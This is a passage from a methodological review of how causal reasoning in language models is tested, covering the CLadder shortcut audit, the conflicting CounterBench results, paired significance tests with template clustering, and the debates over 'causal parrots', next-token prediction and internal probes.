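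| Simple classifier | Train a basic program on word counts and numbers | Surface features are enough to get the score |

### Applying the controls

Deleting an essential fact works best with minimal pairs. Without the brennol sentence, the two versions of the sorvel problem are identical, so a model that gives both the same answer gets exactly one right, whatever it knows about medicine. The expected score after the deletion is therefore 50%. Other sets of questions don't guarantee this score, because a model may be able to guess what is missing.

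"Yes" and "no" answers have to be balanced within each question wording as well as across the whole dataset. If the correct answer is usually "yes" when a question contains "increase" and "no" when it contains "decrease", a model can do well by reading that one word, even if half of all the correct answers are "yes".

Turning on reasoning may raise a model's score only because written steps help with arithmetic. Testing the model on a non-causal task with the same calculations would show how much of the gain comes from better arithmetic.

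Removing part of the prompt exposed faults in several older benchmarks. In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) describe a 2018 experiment in which a program trained on truncated prompts beat chance, although the missing part was needed to answer. They also mention that BERT, an early language model, learned to pick answers on COPA, the set of everyday causal questions, by looking for the word "a".

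Pacchiardi's group trained simple classifiers on 19 newer benchmarks, mostly using counts of words and pairs of adjacent words. On nine of them, the classifiers predicted the correct answers noticeably more often than chance. The researchers then compared language models' accuracy on the questions the classifiers got right and those they got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral AI tended to do better on the first group. The researchers acknowledge that those questions may simply be easier. But if a model does equally well on both groups, the classifiers' features can't explain its score.

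Clarke and colleagues report that CLadder was among the least predictable benchmarks in that study. However, many of CLadder's answers depend on comparing two percentages, which a classifier that only counts words cannot do.

### How CLadder makes its questions

Jin and colleagues released CLadder in 2023. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes each item as combining a causal graph of binary variables, a question, a program that computes the answer, and a template that puts everything into English. The ten question types span Pearl's three levels. The prompt is meant to state the graph and the numbers needed to work out the answer.

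A generator can produce new questions at any time, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them, but it can still learn patterns in the generator's questions. This matters because more than 380 papers cite CLadder and over 20 other evaluations use its questions.

In October 2026, Clarke and colleagues published an audit based on 9,866 newly generated questions. They found several patterns that reveal the answer without any causal reasoning:

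- Many questions about a treatment's effect give the outcome's probability with and without the treatment. Comparing the first two percentages, and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease", gives nearly every answer. Some of these prompts contain as many as seven percentages.
- In questions about collider bias, the answer depends only on the wording. It is always "no" if the question asks whether X affects Y, and always "yes" if it asks whether X does not affect Y.
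- In the easy version of CLadder, the effects in each story always have the same direction, so knowing the story is often enough. The hard version reverses the directions.

Clarke and colleagues then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its features included the question's length, three of the percentages, comparisons between them, and whether the question contained phrases such as "more likely". It correctly answered 86.8% of the questions left out of its training. The table compares it with two OpenAI models.

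| Percentage correct | Random forest | GPT-5.5, reasoning off | GPT-5.5, reasoning on | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a treatment | 96.8 | 96.2 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 56.9 | 94.5 | 69.7 |
| Deterministic counterfactuals | 48.6 | 70.1 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| All ten types | 86.8 | 81.4 | 94.7 | 93.5 |

Language models can learn such patterns quickly. Four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters scored between 52% and 64% at first. After training on 2,000 CLadder questions, all four scored above 80%, and after 16,000 they scored above 94%. CLadder's questions have been on the internet since 2023, so commercial models may well have trained on them too.

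### Removing the graph and the numbers

Clarke and colleagues also deleted parts of the questions. Removing the causal graph, the background conditions or both lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Removing the first percentage, the second or all of them lowered accuracy more, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. The researchers had expected scores to fall to 50%, and they conclude that the models are unlikely to be doing formal causal reasoning.

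The small drop after removing the graph is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a model is told that 60% of treated patients and 40% of untreated patients recover, and is asked whether treatment helps. Without a graph, a sensible reader would assume there is no confounder and answer "yes". The graph matters only if it reverses that answer. If the default assumption gives the correct answer to 96% of the questions, a perfect reasoner's accuracy will fall from 100% to 96% without the graph, about the same drop as for the worst-affected model in the audit. Clarke and colleagues found that two percentages are enough to answer nearly all the treatment questions, which suggests that the graph seldom reverses the answer to those.

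A reader can also beat chance when one percentage is missing. Suppose the two percentages are independent and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Someone who sees only a 90% should guess that the other is lower, and will be right 90% of the time. Averaged over all possible visible values, this strategy gets 75% of questions right, which is 25 points above chance and better than any model in the audit did.

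This doesn't explain the scores when all the percentages were missing, but prior knowledge might. Clarke and colleagues used the generator's "common" settings. If the effects in those stories agree with common sense, as the name suggests, a model can often guess their direction. The collider questions don't need numbers, but they make up only 4% of the set. A better test would delete the deciding sentence from minimal pairs, or let the models answer that the question has no solution.

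When the question includes all the needed information, GPT-5.5 does not seem to depend on the story. With reasoning on, it scored 94.2% on the easy version of CLadder, 94.5% on the hard version, where the effects are reversed, and 94.1% on questions with nonsense words. A model that guessed from the story would do much worse on at least one of these sets, but comparing percentages would work on all three.

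The scores by question type are also evidence against the idea that the models rely on CLadder's patterns. On deterministic counterfactuals, which ask what would have happened under fixed rules, the forest did no better than chance, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 94% right. The forest's features cannot explain that score, though a subtler pattern could. On collider questions, where the wording reveals every answer, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 69.7% with reasoning on. A model that had learned the generator's patterns should have scored higher, but a model that reasoned from the graph should have too.

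The audit's best evidence that models rely on incidental wording comes from an experiment that deleted one token at a time. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 runs, but almost never after the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question correctly only 8% of the time. Reasoning was apparently off, and turning it on raised GPT-5.2's score on this type of question from 74.9% to 99.1%, so the experiment needs repeating with reasoning on.

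The audit shows convincingly that a high CLadder score is not enough to establish causal reasoning. The further claim that the models most likely learned the generator's patterns has much less support.

### Conflicting scores on CounterBench

Clarke and colleagues' last argument is that success on CLadder does not carry over to CounterBench, a similar benchmark. For *CounterBench*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025) generated 1,200 yes-or-no questions about the links between five to nine events with invented names. In one, "nuv" causes "druk", the absence of "druk" causes "plog", and a chain of further events leads from "plog" to "wrox". Without "nuv", there is no "druk", so "wrox" still occurs. Two PhD students who knew causal inference averaged 97.75% on 200 of the questions.

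Clarke and colleagues tested seven commercial models on CounterBench, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.6 Sol, and all scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. GPT-5.5 scored 51.9% with reasoning off and 50.3% with it on. But when Wang and colleagues ran six frontier models on the same benchmark, the scores ranged from 76.7% to 85.7%, with GPT-5.5 at 83.6%. Chance can't explain a gap of more than 30 points for GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of this size, so the two studies must have differed in their prompts, scoring or data.

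The prompt may have lowered the scores, because Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers. In the original study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 52.8% with a standard prompt, 75.8% when told to work through the causal steps, and 89.4% with a more detailed procedure and worked examples. But asking for one-word answers should not hurt GPT-5.5 as much when it can reason before answering, and it scored 94% on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals in that mode.

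When a score is near 50%, researchers should read the model's answers. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B gave the same answer to every question in four of CounterBench's five categories, which produces a score of exactly 50%. Unusable answers can push a score below 50%. Babbage-002, an older OpenAI model, scored 9.8% with the step-by-step prompt because most of its answers were neither "yes" nor "no". Researchers should also include a few very easy questions, such as whether B would occur without A if only A causes B. If a frontier model scores 50% on those too, the problem is in the set-up.

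CounterBench may also have shortcuts, because Clarke and colleagues' random forest scored 79.1% on it. They call this transfer, which suggests that they trained the forest on CLadder, but they don't clearly state which questions they trained it on. Transfer from CLadder would be surprising, since the forest scored only 48.6% on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals.

In either case, surface features predict most of CounterBench's answers. The frontier models' scores of around 80% in the study by Wang and colleagues are close to the forest's, so they are not strong evidence of counterfactual reasoning either. One possible cue is the word "or", which is among the forest's features. If each event depends on the one before it, removing the first event stops the last, but "or" can indicate that either of two events is enough to cause the next, in which case the last event may still occur.

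Some of what models learn from CLadder carries over to CounterBench. The four open models scored about 50% on CounterBench before training and between 59% and 72% after training on 4,000 CLadder questions. If the commercial models had learned the same patterns from CLadder, they should have scored above chance too.

### Testing a change in accuracy

Suppose a model answers 200 questions before and after a change to the context. If its score changes, researchers have to decide whether the difference could be due to chance.

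| | Right after the change | Wrong after the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before the change** | 110 | 30 |
| **Wrong before the change** | 10 | 50 |

Accuracy falls from 70% to 60%. McNemar's test uses only the 40 questions where the model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the change had no effect on overall accuracy, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact p-value is the probability that 40 tosses split at least as unevenly as 30 to 10:

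p = 2 × Σ_{k=0}^{10} C(40, k) / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.002

Here C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 40 questions, and the factor of 2 counts uneven splits in either direction. A 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 4 to 16 points.

Comparing the two runs as if they used different questions would give a p-value of about 0.04, because it ignores which two answers belong to the same question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing scores question by question for this reason. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that researchers can detect differences several times smaller if they also average over repeated answers to each question.

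The same 10-point fall is less convincing if more answers change. If 70 questions go from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, the p-value is about 0.08. Researchers should therefore report both counts. If 20 questions changed in each direction, accuracy would stay the same even though 40 answers had changed.

A small p-value also doesn't show what caused the fall. If researchers alter only the questions that a model got right the first time, its score can fall even when the alterations have no effect. For example, a model with an 80% chance of getting each question right on every run will score 100% on the selected questions in the first run and about 80% in a second run with the same wording. Rerunning the selected questions unaltered would reveal this drop.

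Testing many results separately also raises the chance of a false positive. If a change has no effect on any of CLadder's ten question types, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. *FutureBench* (2026), which studies conflicts between a model's knowledge and its context, addresses this by naming one McNemar test as its main test and calling the rest exploratory.

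### Questions that share a template

McNemar's test also assumes that the questions are independent, which is rarely true when they come from templates. Twenty sorvel problems with different numbers share the same sentences and graph. If one phrase confuses a model, the model may get all twenty wrong for that reason, so the twenty errors are evidence of only one mistake.

Suppose the 200 questions above came from 20 templates with ten questions each. In the extreme case, all ten questions from a template have the same outcome. The 30 questions that went from right to wrong then come from three templates, and the 10 that went from wrong to right come from one. If we count templates instead of questions, the split is 3 to 1 and the p-value rises from 0.002 to about 0.63.

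Real cases usually lie somewhere in between. With m questions per template and an average correlation of r between their changes in score, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1) × r)

With ten questions per template and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is about 1.7, which widens the confidence interval for the 10-point fall to about 0 to 20 points.

Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) examined nine pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects. The benchmark was too small to separate four of the pairs reliably, or six of them when Kotawala allowed for questions on the same subject being related.

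The usual remedy is to resample whole groups when estimating uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by keeping all paraphrases of a question together. For causal tests, the group should be the template, and writing more templates will usually help more than putting new numbers into old ones. CLadder's easy version has only 37 stories with ordinary words. Clarke and colleagues treat the questions as independent, so their margins of error of one point or less probably understate the uncertainty about how the models would do on new stories.

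### A checklist for published studies

- Did the researchers test the question without its context, and the context without its essential facts? What would a good guesser score on those prompts?
- How often does the changed fact reverse the correct answer?
- Did a person or a program confirm that every altered question still has one correct answer?
- How often did each model answer "yes", and how many answers were unusable?
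- Did the researchers give the exact prompt, model version and reasoning setting, and did the same set-up work on very easy questions?
- How well did a simple classifier do, and how did the models score on the questions it got wrong?
- How many answers went from right to wrong, and how many from wrong to right? How many changed when the researchers reran the original prompt?
- How many separate templates are behind the questions, and do the error bars allow for them?
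- Did the researchers choose the main comparison before they saw the results?

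## What a given pattern of answers can and cannot show

Good controls rule out some explanations for a result but often leave more than one. For each of five common results, the table lists two explanations and a further test that would help researchers choose between them.

| Result | One explanation | Another explanation | Test that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer follows the passage | The model inferred it | The model found it in the text | Use longer chains of inference |
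| The answer ignores the passage | The model relied on memory | The model had good reason to distrust the passage | Vary the reliability of the source |
| The answer repeats a demonstration's | The model took a shortcut | The model guessed that the asker wanted this | State what the demonstration is for |
| Scores rise after demonstrations | They taught the model a procedure | They prompted it to use one it already had | Compare bare answers with explanations |
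| The answer is wrong | The model can't make the inference | The wording, format or lack of reasoning time got in the way | Change the format and turn reasoning on |

### Answers that follow or ignore a passage

If a passage gives only a premise, a model can't copy the conclusion from it, but the remaining inference may be very small. In the cider question with the weevil passage, the model only has to infer cheaper cider from more apples, and its training data probably contains many sentences linking good harvests with low prices. Longer chains of events require more inference. If a model follows each link correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it should get about 86% of three-link chains and 74% of six-link chains right. A much steeper fall would suggest that it can follow the individual links but has trouble combining them.

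A model that ignores a passage may be weighing the evidence sensibly. Suppose a reader gives a surprising claim a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, and a passage would make the claim 95% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. Reading a passage that makes the claim multiplies the odds by 19, from 1:999 to 19:999, so the claim still has only about a 2% chance of being true. If a claim about an obscure subject starts at even odds, the same evidence raises its probability to 95%. A careful reader would therefore reject passages that contradict well-known facts and accept those about obscure subjects. A model that answers from memory when it can and from the text when it can't would produce the same pattern.

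Changing the stated reliability of the source would help distinguish a careful reader from a model that relies on memory. If such passages were described as wrong only once in a million times, the careful reader should accept the surprising claim, while the model that relies on memory should not change its answer. The original and changed prompts need to sound equally confident, because an authoritative tone alone can sway a model, as Shih and colleagues found with the colour of grass.

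### Answers that depend on demonstrations

Repeating a demonstration's answer can be a fair guess at what the asker wants. Someone who labels eight cheerful film reviews "negative" may well want the ninth labelled the same way. This justification is weaker for the sorvel problem, which has a correct answer. Copying a demonstration's method is easier to defend, since the asker may be using a worked example that compares the totals to request that calculation. Researchers can run the same prompt with and without a sentence explaining what the example is for. In the memory experiment by Tang and colleagues, an instruction to prioritize the current question removed nearly all the harm from stored answers, so those models could disregard an example when told to.

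It is hard to tell whether demonstrations taught a model something or brought out an ability it already had, but counting the information in them partly helps. Once the questions are fixed, five yes-or-no answers carry at most five bits, which is enough to pick one of 32 equally likely procedures but far too little to spell out the adjustment formula. If five answers without explanations are enough to make a model adjust correctly on new problems, it must have already known most of the procedure.

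Explanations can contain the whole formula, so success after reading them fits both accounts, as Zečević and colleagues conceded about their own tests. A smaller gap between scores on original and renamed versions also doesn't necessarily mean that the model improved. In the Caliper study by Yu and Zhou, demonstrations narrowed this gap mainly by lowering scores on the original names.

### Wrong answers

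*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) informally treats each change to a task's assumptions as a causal intervention. Under this interpretation, a model that fails after the change has not robustly learned how the state of the world affects the answer. This assumes that the question fairly tested what the model had learned.

An earlier version of the story experiments by Yamin, Gupta and colleagues suggests that the form of the question strongly affects how well models do. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024) reports that models often did poorly on longer stories, but did much better when asked only to extract a causal graph. More complicated graphs, such as those with colliders, lowered performance only slightly.

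Ding and Zhang (2026) make the stronger claim, in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, that the yes-or-no answer format is the weak point. They used CLadder questions whose evidence contradicts common sense, such as evidence that smoking prevents lung cancer. Qwen2.5-7B scored 26% when asked whether one thing caused the other, but 99% when asked to choose between an arrow from cause to effect and one in the opposite direction.

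However, the two formats test different things. In a world where smoking prevents cancer, the arrow still runs from smoking to cancer, so a model can choose the right arrow from common knowledge without accounting for the reversed effect. A fairer comparison would offer a choice between "smoking raises the risk" and "smoking lowers the risk".

### The causal parrots argument

Zečević and colleagues give three reasons for believing that language models are not causal:

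1. The models learn from text and not from physical measurements, so they cannot work out a mechanism from data.
2. They contain no explicit causal assumptions, such as equations stating how one variable depends on others.
3. According to the causal hierarchy theorem, observational data without causal assumptions cannot settle questions about interventions.

Models sometimes succeed at causal questions, even though these reasons suggest they should fail. The proposed explanation is that text can supply the missing assumptions. Zečević and colleagues illustrate this with the correlation between countries' chocolate consumption and their numbers of Nobel laureates, which they attribute to national wealth.

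In a simplified version, three fair coins determine everything. One stands for wealth. Chocolate consumption (X) is high if the wealth coin and a second coin both land heads, and the number of laureates (Y) is high if the wealth coin and a third coin both land heads. This gives

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1/2

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = P(Y = 1) = 1/4

If we observe that a country eats a lot of chocolate, we learn that its wealth coin landed heads, which makes a high number of laureates more likely. Making a country eat more chocolate has no effect on the wealth coin. We can't tell from the figures for chocolate and laureates which number answers the question about intervention, but we can tell from a text that states the causal graph. Zečević and colleagues use the term "meta SCM" for a structural causal model (SCM) whose variables include such facts about another SCM.

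They then conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact was in its training data and giving that fact minimises its training error. On this view, the model has learned correlations between questions and statements of causal facts, and repeats those statements.

The explanation weakens the appeal to the causal hierarchy theorem, because the theorem doesn't rule out correct answers about interventions if the training text supplies causal assumptions. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) points out that scientific writing is full of interventional claims, such as "clamping X₂ breaks the spurious correlation between X₁ and X₃". Lampinen and colleagues made a similar point about reports of experiments. A prompt can also state the assumptions, as the sorvel problem does, in which case a model needs only the table and the right formula.

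The objection about physical measurements concerns where a model's knowledge came from. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer also learned it from others, and Zečević and colleagues themselves note that people simply recall the link between altitude and temperature. Even without explicit equations, a network could perform an equivalent calculation.

Low training error does not mean that a model is reciting memorised answers. Suppose its training text contains a thousand adjustment exercises, each with different numbers. Learning the adjustment formula would reduce its errors on all of them and on new exercises, while memorising the answers would help only with exercises it had seen. Training would therefore favour a general procedure if the network could learn one.

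Zečević and colleagues say that proving the conjecture would require identifying the meta SCM behind the training data, showing that answering with causal facts reduces training error the most, and showing that models give those facts. They consider the first two tasks infeasible or extremely difficult, so they tested only the third. In their abstract, they state that language models "cannot be causal", but in their discussion they say that a definitive answer about the conjecture is not yet possible.

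"Causal Parrots" reports a result that is hard to reconcile with the strict version of its conjecture. GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about causal chains of made-up things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg" without any demonstrations, while GPT-3 got none right. Six questions are very few, but GPT-4 is unlikely to have read about these invented causes. The conjecture could accommodate the result by counting general rules as facts, such as "if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C". But then a model would count as a parrot even if it could apply such rules to any new problem.

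### Whether next-token prediction prevents causal reasoning

Chi and colleagues argue that the way language models learn makes them rely mainly on level-1 reasoning, the quick retrieval of causal knowledge. The models learn to predict each token from those before it, but a text can mention an effect before its cause, such as a school closure before the rain that caused it. Chi and colleagues infer that models memorise common ways of expressing causal knowledge, and go wrong when a text is unfamiliar and mentions things out of causal order. They also expect errors when a common sequence of words conflicts with the facts.

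Predicting words in order does not require assuming that earlier words cause later ones. The probability of any text of n words can be written as

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

This equation is true whatever the text is about, and it allows a model to use a causal link from effect to cause, as the model must to predict "rain" after "The school closed because of the".

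Yamin, Gupta and colleagues found that models often infer causes from the order in which a story presents events, which can mislead them. Asking the same models for a causal graph helped, even though they were still predicting one token at a time, so next-token prediction alone can't explain their mistakes.

Chi and colleagues also concede that models have seen many phrasings of the same idea in training and can therefore answer some complex questions correctly. The title of their section, "Autoregressive LLMs are not Necessarily Causal", is reasonable because training on next tokens doesn't guarantee causal reasoning, but that doesn't mean such training prevents it. They restrict their study to questions with a single cause and effect, excluding mediators and numerical estimates, so their conclusion doesn't cover problems like sorvel.

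Producing text one token at a time limits how much a model can compute before it answers. A standard transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Adjusting for brennol takes four multiplications, two additions and a comparison, and a model that has to answer in one word must do all of this before writing anything. A model that can write out its steps can calculate one product, write it down and use it later. Most of the models in Caliper had to answer immediately, so this limit may explain some of their failures. A model that writes "yes" before its reasoning also can't change that word, and its explanation may then justify a wrong answer.

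*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) presents a proof that models fail to discover causal graphs from statistical evidence because of a "fundamental geometric obstruction" in how they learn, which more data, larger models or better prompts would not remove. The proof appears to depend on the "lazy regime", in which training hardly changes a network's internal features, so it may not apply to large models whose features do change. A model that cannot discover a causal graph could also still use one stated in the prompt.

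### Whether applying a learned rule is reasoning

Suppose a model learned Pearl's back-door criterion from a textbook and applies it correctly to the confounder version of the sorvel problem. Because sorvel is an invented drug, the model could not have learned from any text that sorvel raises the recovery rate from 55% to 65%.

This answer would count as level-2 reasoning under Chi and colleagues' definitions, because the model deduces new causal knowledge from its memory and the prompt. Zečević and colleagues reach similar conclusions about language models, but would probably call this answer knowing rather than understanding. They associate understanding with learning from physical measurements, and compare models that follow worked examples to children who carry out the steps of an algorithm without understanding them.

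Most students also learn the back-door criterion from a book or a teacher. If every use of a learned rule counted as recall, very little of what people do in statistics would count as causal reasoning. A more useful test is how wide a range of problems the rule works for and whether the model applies it to the right ones. The back-door criterion works for all three graphs of the sorvel problem, while "adjust for whatever came before the treatment" fails on the one with the two genes. A model that got all three right with new names and numbers would be doing what most people mean by causal reasoning, wherever it had learned the rule.

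### Training models on worlds with known causes

Changing a prompt can't reveal what a commercial model saw in training, but researchers can control part of a model's training. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* (2026) describes an experiment with artificial worlds that have a known causal graph and true-or-false rules. The researchers turned observations from each world into text, fine-tuned language models on it, and tested them on simple predictions, associations and interventions.

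The models learned individual mechanisms and could handle a shift in how often different situations occurred, provided the training data included some examples of the new mix. But they struggled to combine mechanisms into new chains, work with new causal structures and transfer what they had learned to related tasks. The researchers conclude that the models learn local causal information without forming an accurate internal model of the world.

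Suppose a model has learned during fine-tuning that opening a valve starts a pump and that the pump triggers an alarm. If it fails to predict what opening the valve does to the alarm, it may not represent the system as a connected whole, or it may have trouble combining any two facts learned in fine-tuning, causal or not. Stating both rules in the prompt would show whether the model can combine them when it doesn't have to recall them. Testing it on equally long chains of non-causal facts, such as family relationships, would show whether the problem is specific to causal facts.

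Transformers trained differently can generalise more widely. Xun cites Vashishtha and colleagues (2024), who trained transformers from scratch on symbolic demonstrations of causal rules and found that these models could handle graphs more complex than those in training. They learned the rules directly, while the models in the synthetic worlds had to infer mechanisms from observations. The difference in results may therefore come from what the models were taught rather than from a fixed limit on what transformers can learn.

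### Changing the written reasoning

If a model writes a correct causal argument before its answer, the argument may have produced the answer or only accompanied it. *Correlation or Causation* tests this by changing one part of the process at a time. It replaces the written steps with randomised ones, or adds a false hint to the instructions, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer, and checks whether accuracy falls significantly. The table shows one example of each outcome, with accuracy in percent.

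| Model and task | Unchanged | Random steps | False hint | What significantly affected the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, three-digit multiplication | 81.6 | 4.0 | 84.8 | Steps only |
| GPT-4, nine-digit addition | 99.8 | 99.4 | 82.6 | Hint only |
| DeepSeek-R1, nine-digit addition | 99.6 | 27.8 | 97.8 | Both |
| GPT-4, school maths problems (GSM8K) | 94.6 | 93.2 | 94.6 | Neither |

The researchers consider the pattern ideal when only the steps affect the answer. Ordinary language models showed this pattern in 9 of 30 combinations of model and task, and reasoning models showed it in 19 of 30. The researchers credit much of the improvement to reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct this way, the number of tasks with the ideal pattern rose from one to four out of six, although average accuracy rose only from 59% to 62%.

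All the tasks were mathematics or logic, so "causal" in this study refers to what influences a model's answer, not to whether the model can answer causal questions. The classification also depends heavily on statistical significance. Random steps lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 4.9 points on a logic test with 204 questions, but the researchers counted this as no effect because the drop wasn't significant. They did count DeepSeek-R1's drop of only 1.8 points on addition after the false hint as an effect.

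A model can give answers that neither change affects without having memorised the solutions, although the researchers interpret such answers as a sign of memorisation. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed this pattern on nine-digit addition when given four or eight demonstrations, and there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers, far too many to memorise. A model may instead work out the answer without using the written steps.

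Following the written steps isn't always desirable, since a good reasoner should reject steps that make no sense. Researchers could insert reasoning written for the mediator version of the sorvel problem into the confounder version. If the answer changed from "yes" to "no", the written steps must have influenced it. If it stayed "yes", the model might have noticed the mismatch or never used the steps. Asking the model separately whether the reasoning fits the question would help distinguish these cases.

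### Measuring internal activity

Like Kong and Li, Ding and Zhang trained a probe, a simple classifier of a model's internal activity. They trained it on questions that agree with common sense and tested it on 80 that contradict it. The probe identified the answer supported by the evidence at least 96.9% of the time in all eight models, which had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time. Ding and Zhang conclude that the models often represent the right causal direction internally but fail to express it.

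The probe may have been detecting something simpler. It scored 96.9% even on the smallest model, and Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label it predicted was partly confounded with the format of the question. In a stricter test with six kinds of question, Qwen2.5-14B and the probe were both right every time, so there was no gap between them. When Ding and Zhang left two of the kinds out of the probe's training, it scored only 8.3% on one of them, while the model answered every question of that kind correctly. A probe can therefore miss information that the model uses successfully.

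Changing a model's internal activity can show whether it uses what a probe finds. Ding and Zhang identified a direction in Qwen2.5-7B's activity that they associated with causal answers. Removing it almost eliminated the difference between the model's predictions for 30 pairs of prompts with cause and effect swapped, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. But shifting the activity along the causal direction did not reliably change the model's answers. Replacing all the activity at the last token in layer 27 with the activity from a matching commonsense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B has only 28 layers, so this swap may have just transferred an answer that the model had almost finished producing.

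Xun used similar swaps to trace the effect of misleading observational records to the middle layers of a small transformer. Locating the effect narrows down where the model goes wrong, but it doesn't show what the model computes there.

A more informative experiment would transfer activity between sorvel problems with different numbers. The source would be a confounder version in which 30% of patients have high brennol, so its correct recovery rates are 75% and 65%. The target would be the original mediator version, where the correct rates are 50% and 70%. If the swap transferred a finished answer, the model would give 75% and 65%. If it transferred only the direction of the arrow, the model should adjust the target's own table and give 65% and 55%. Researchers could run this experiment on open-weight models, but outsiders can't run it on closed commercial ones.
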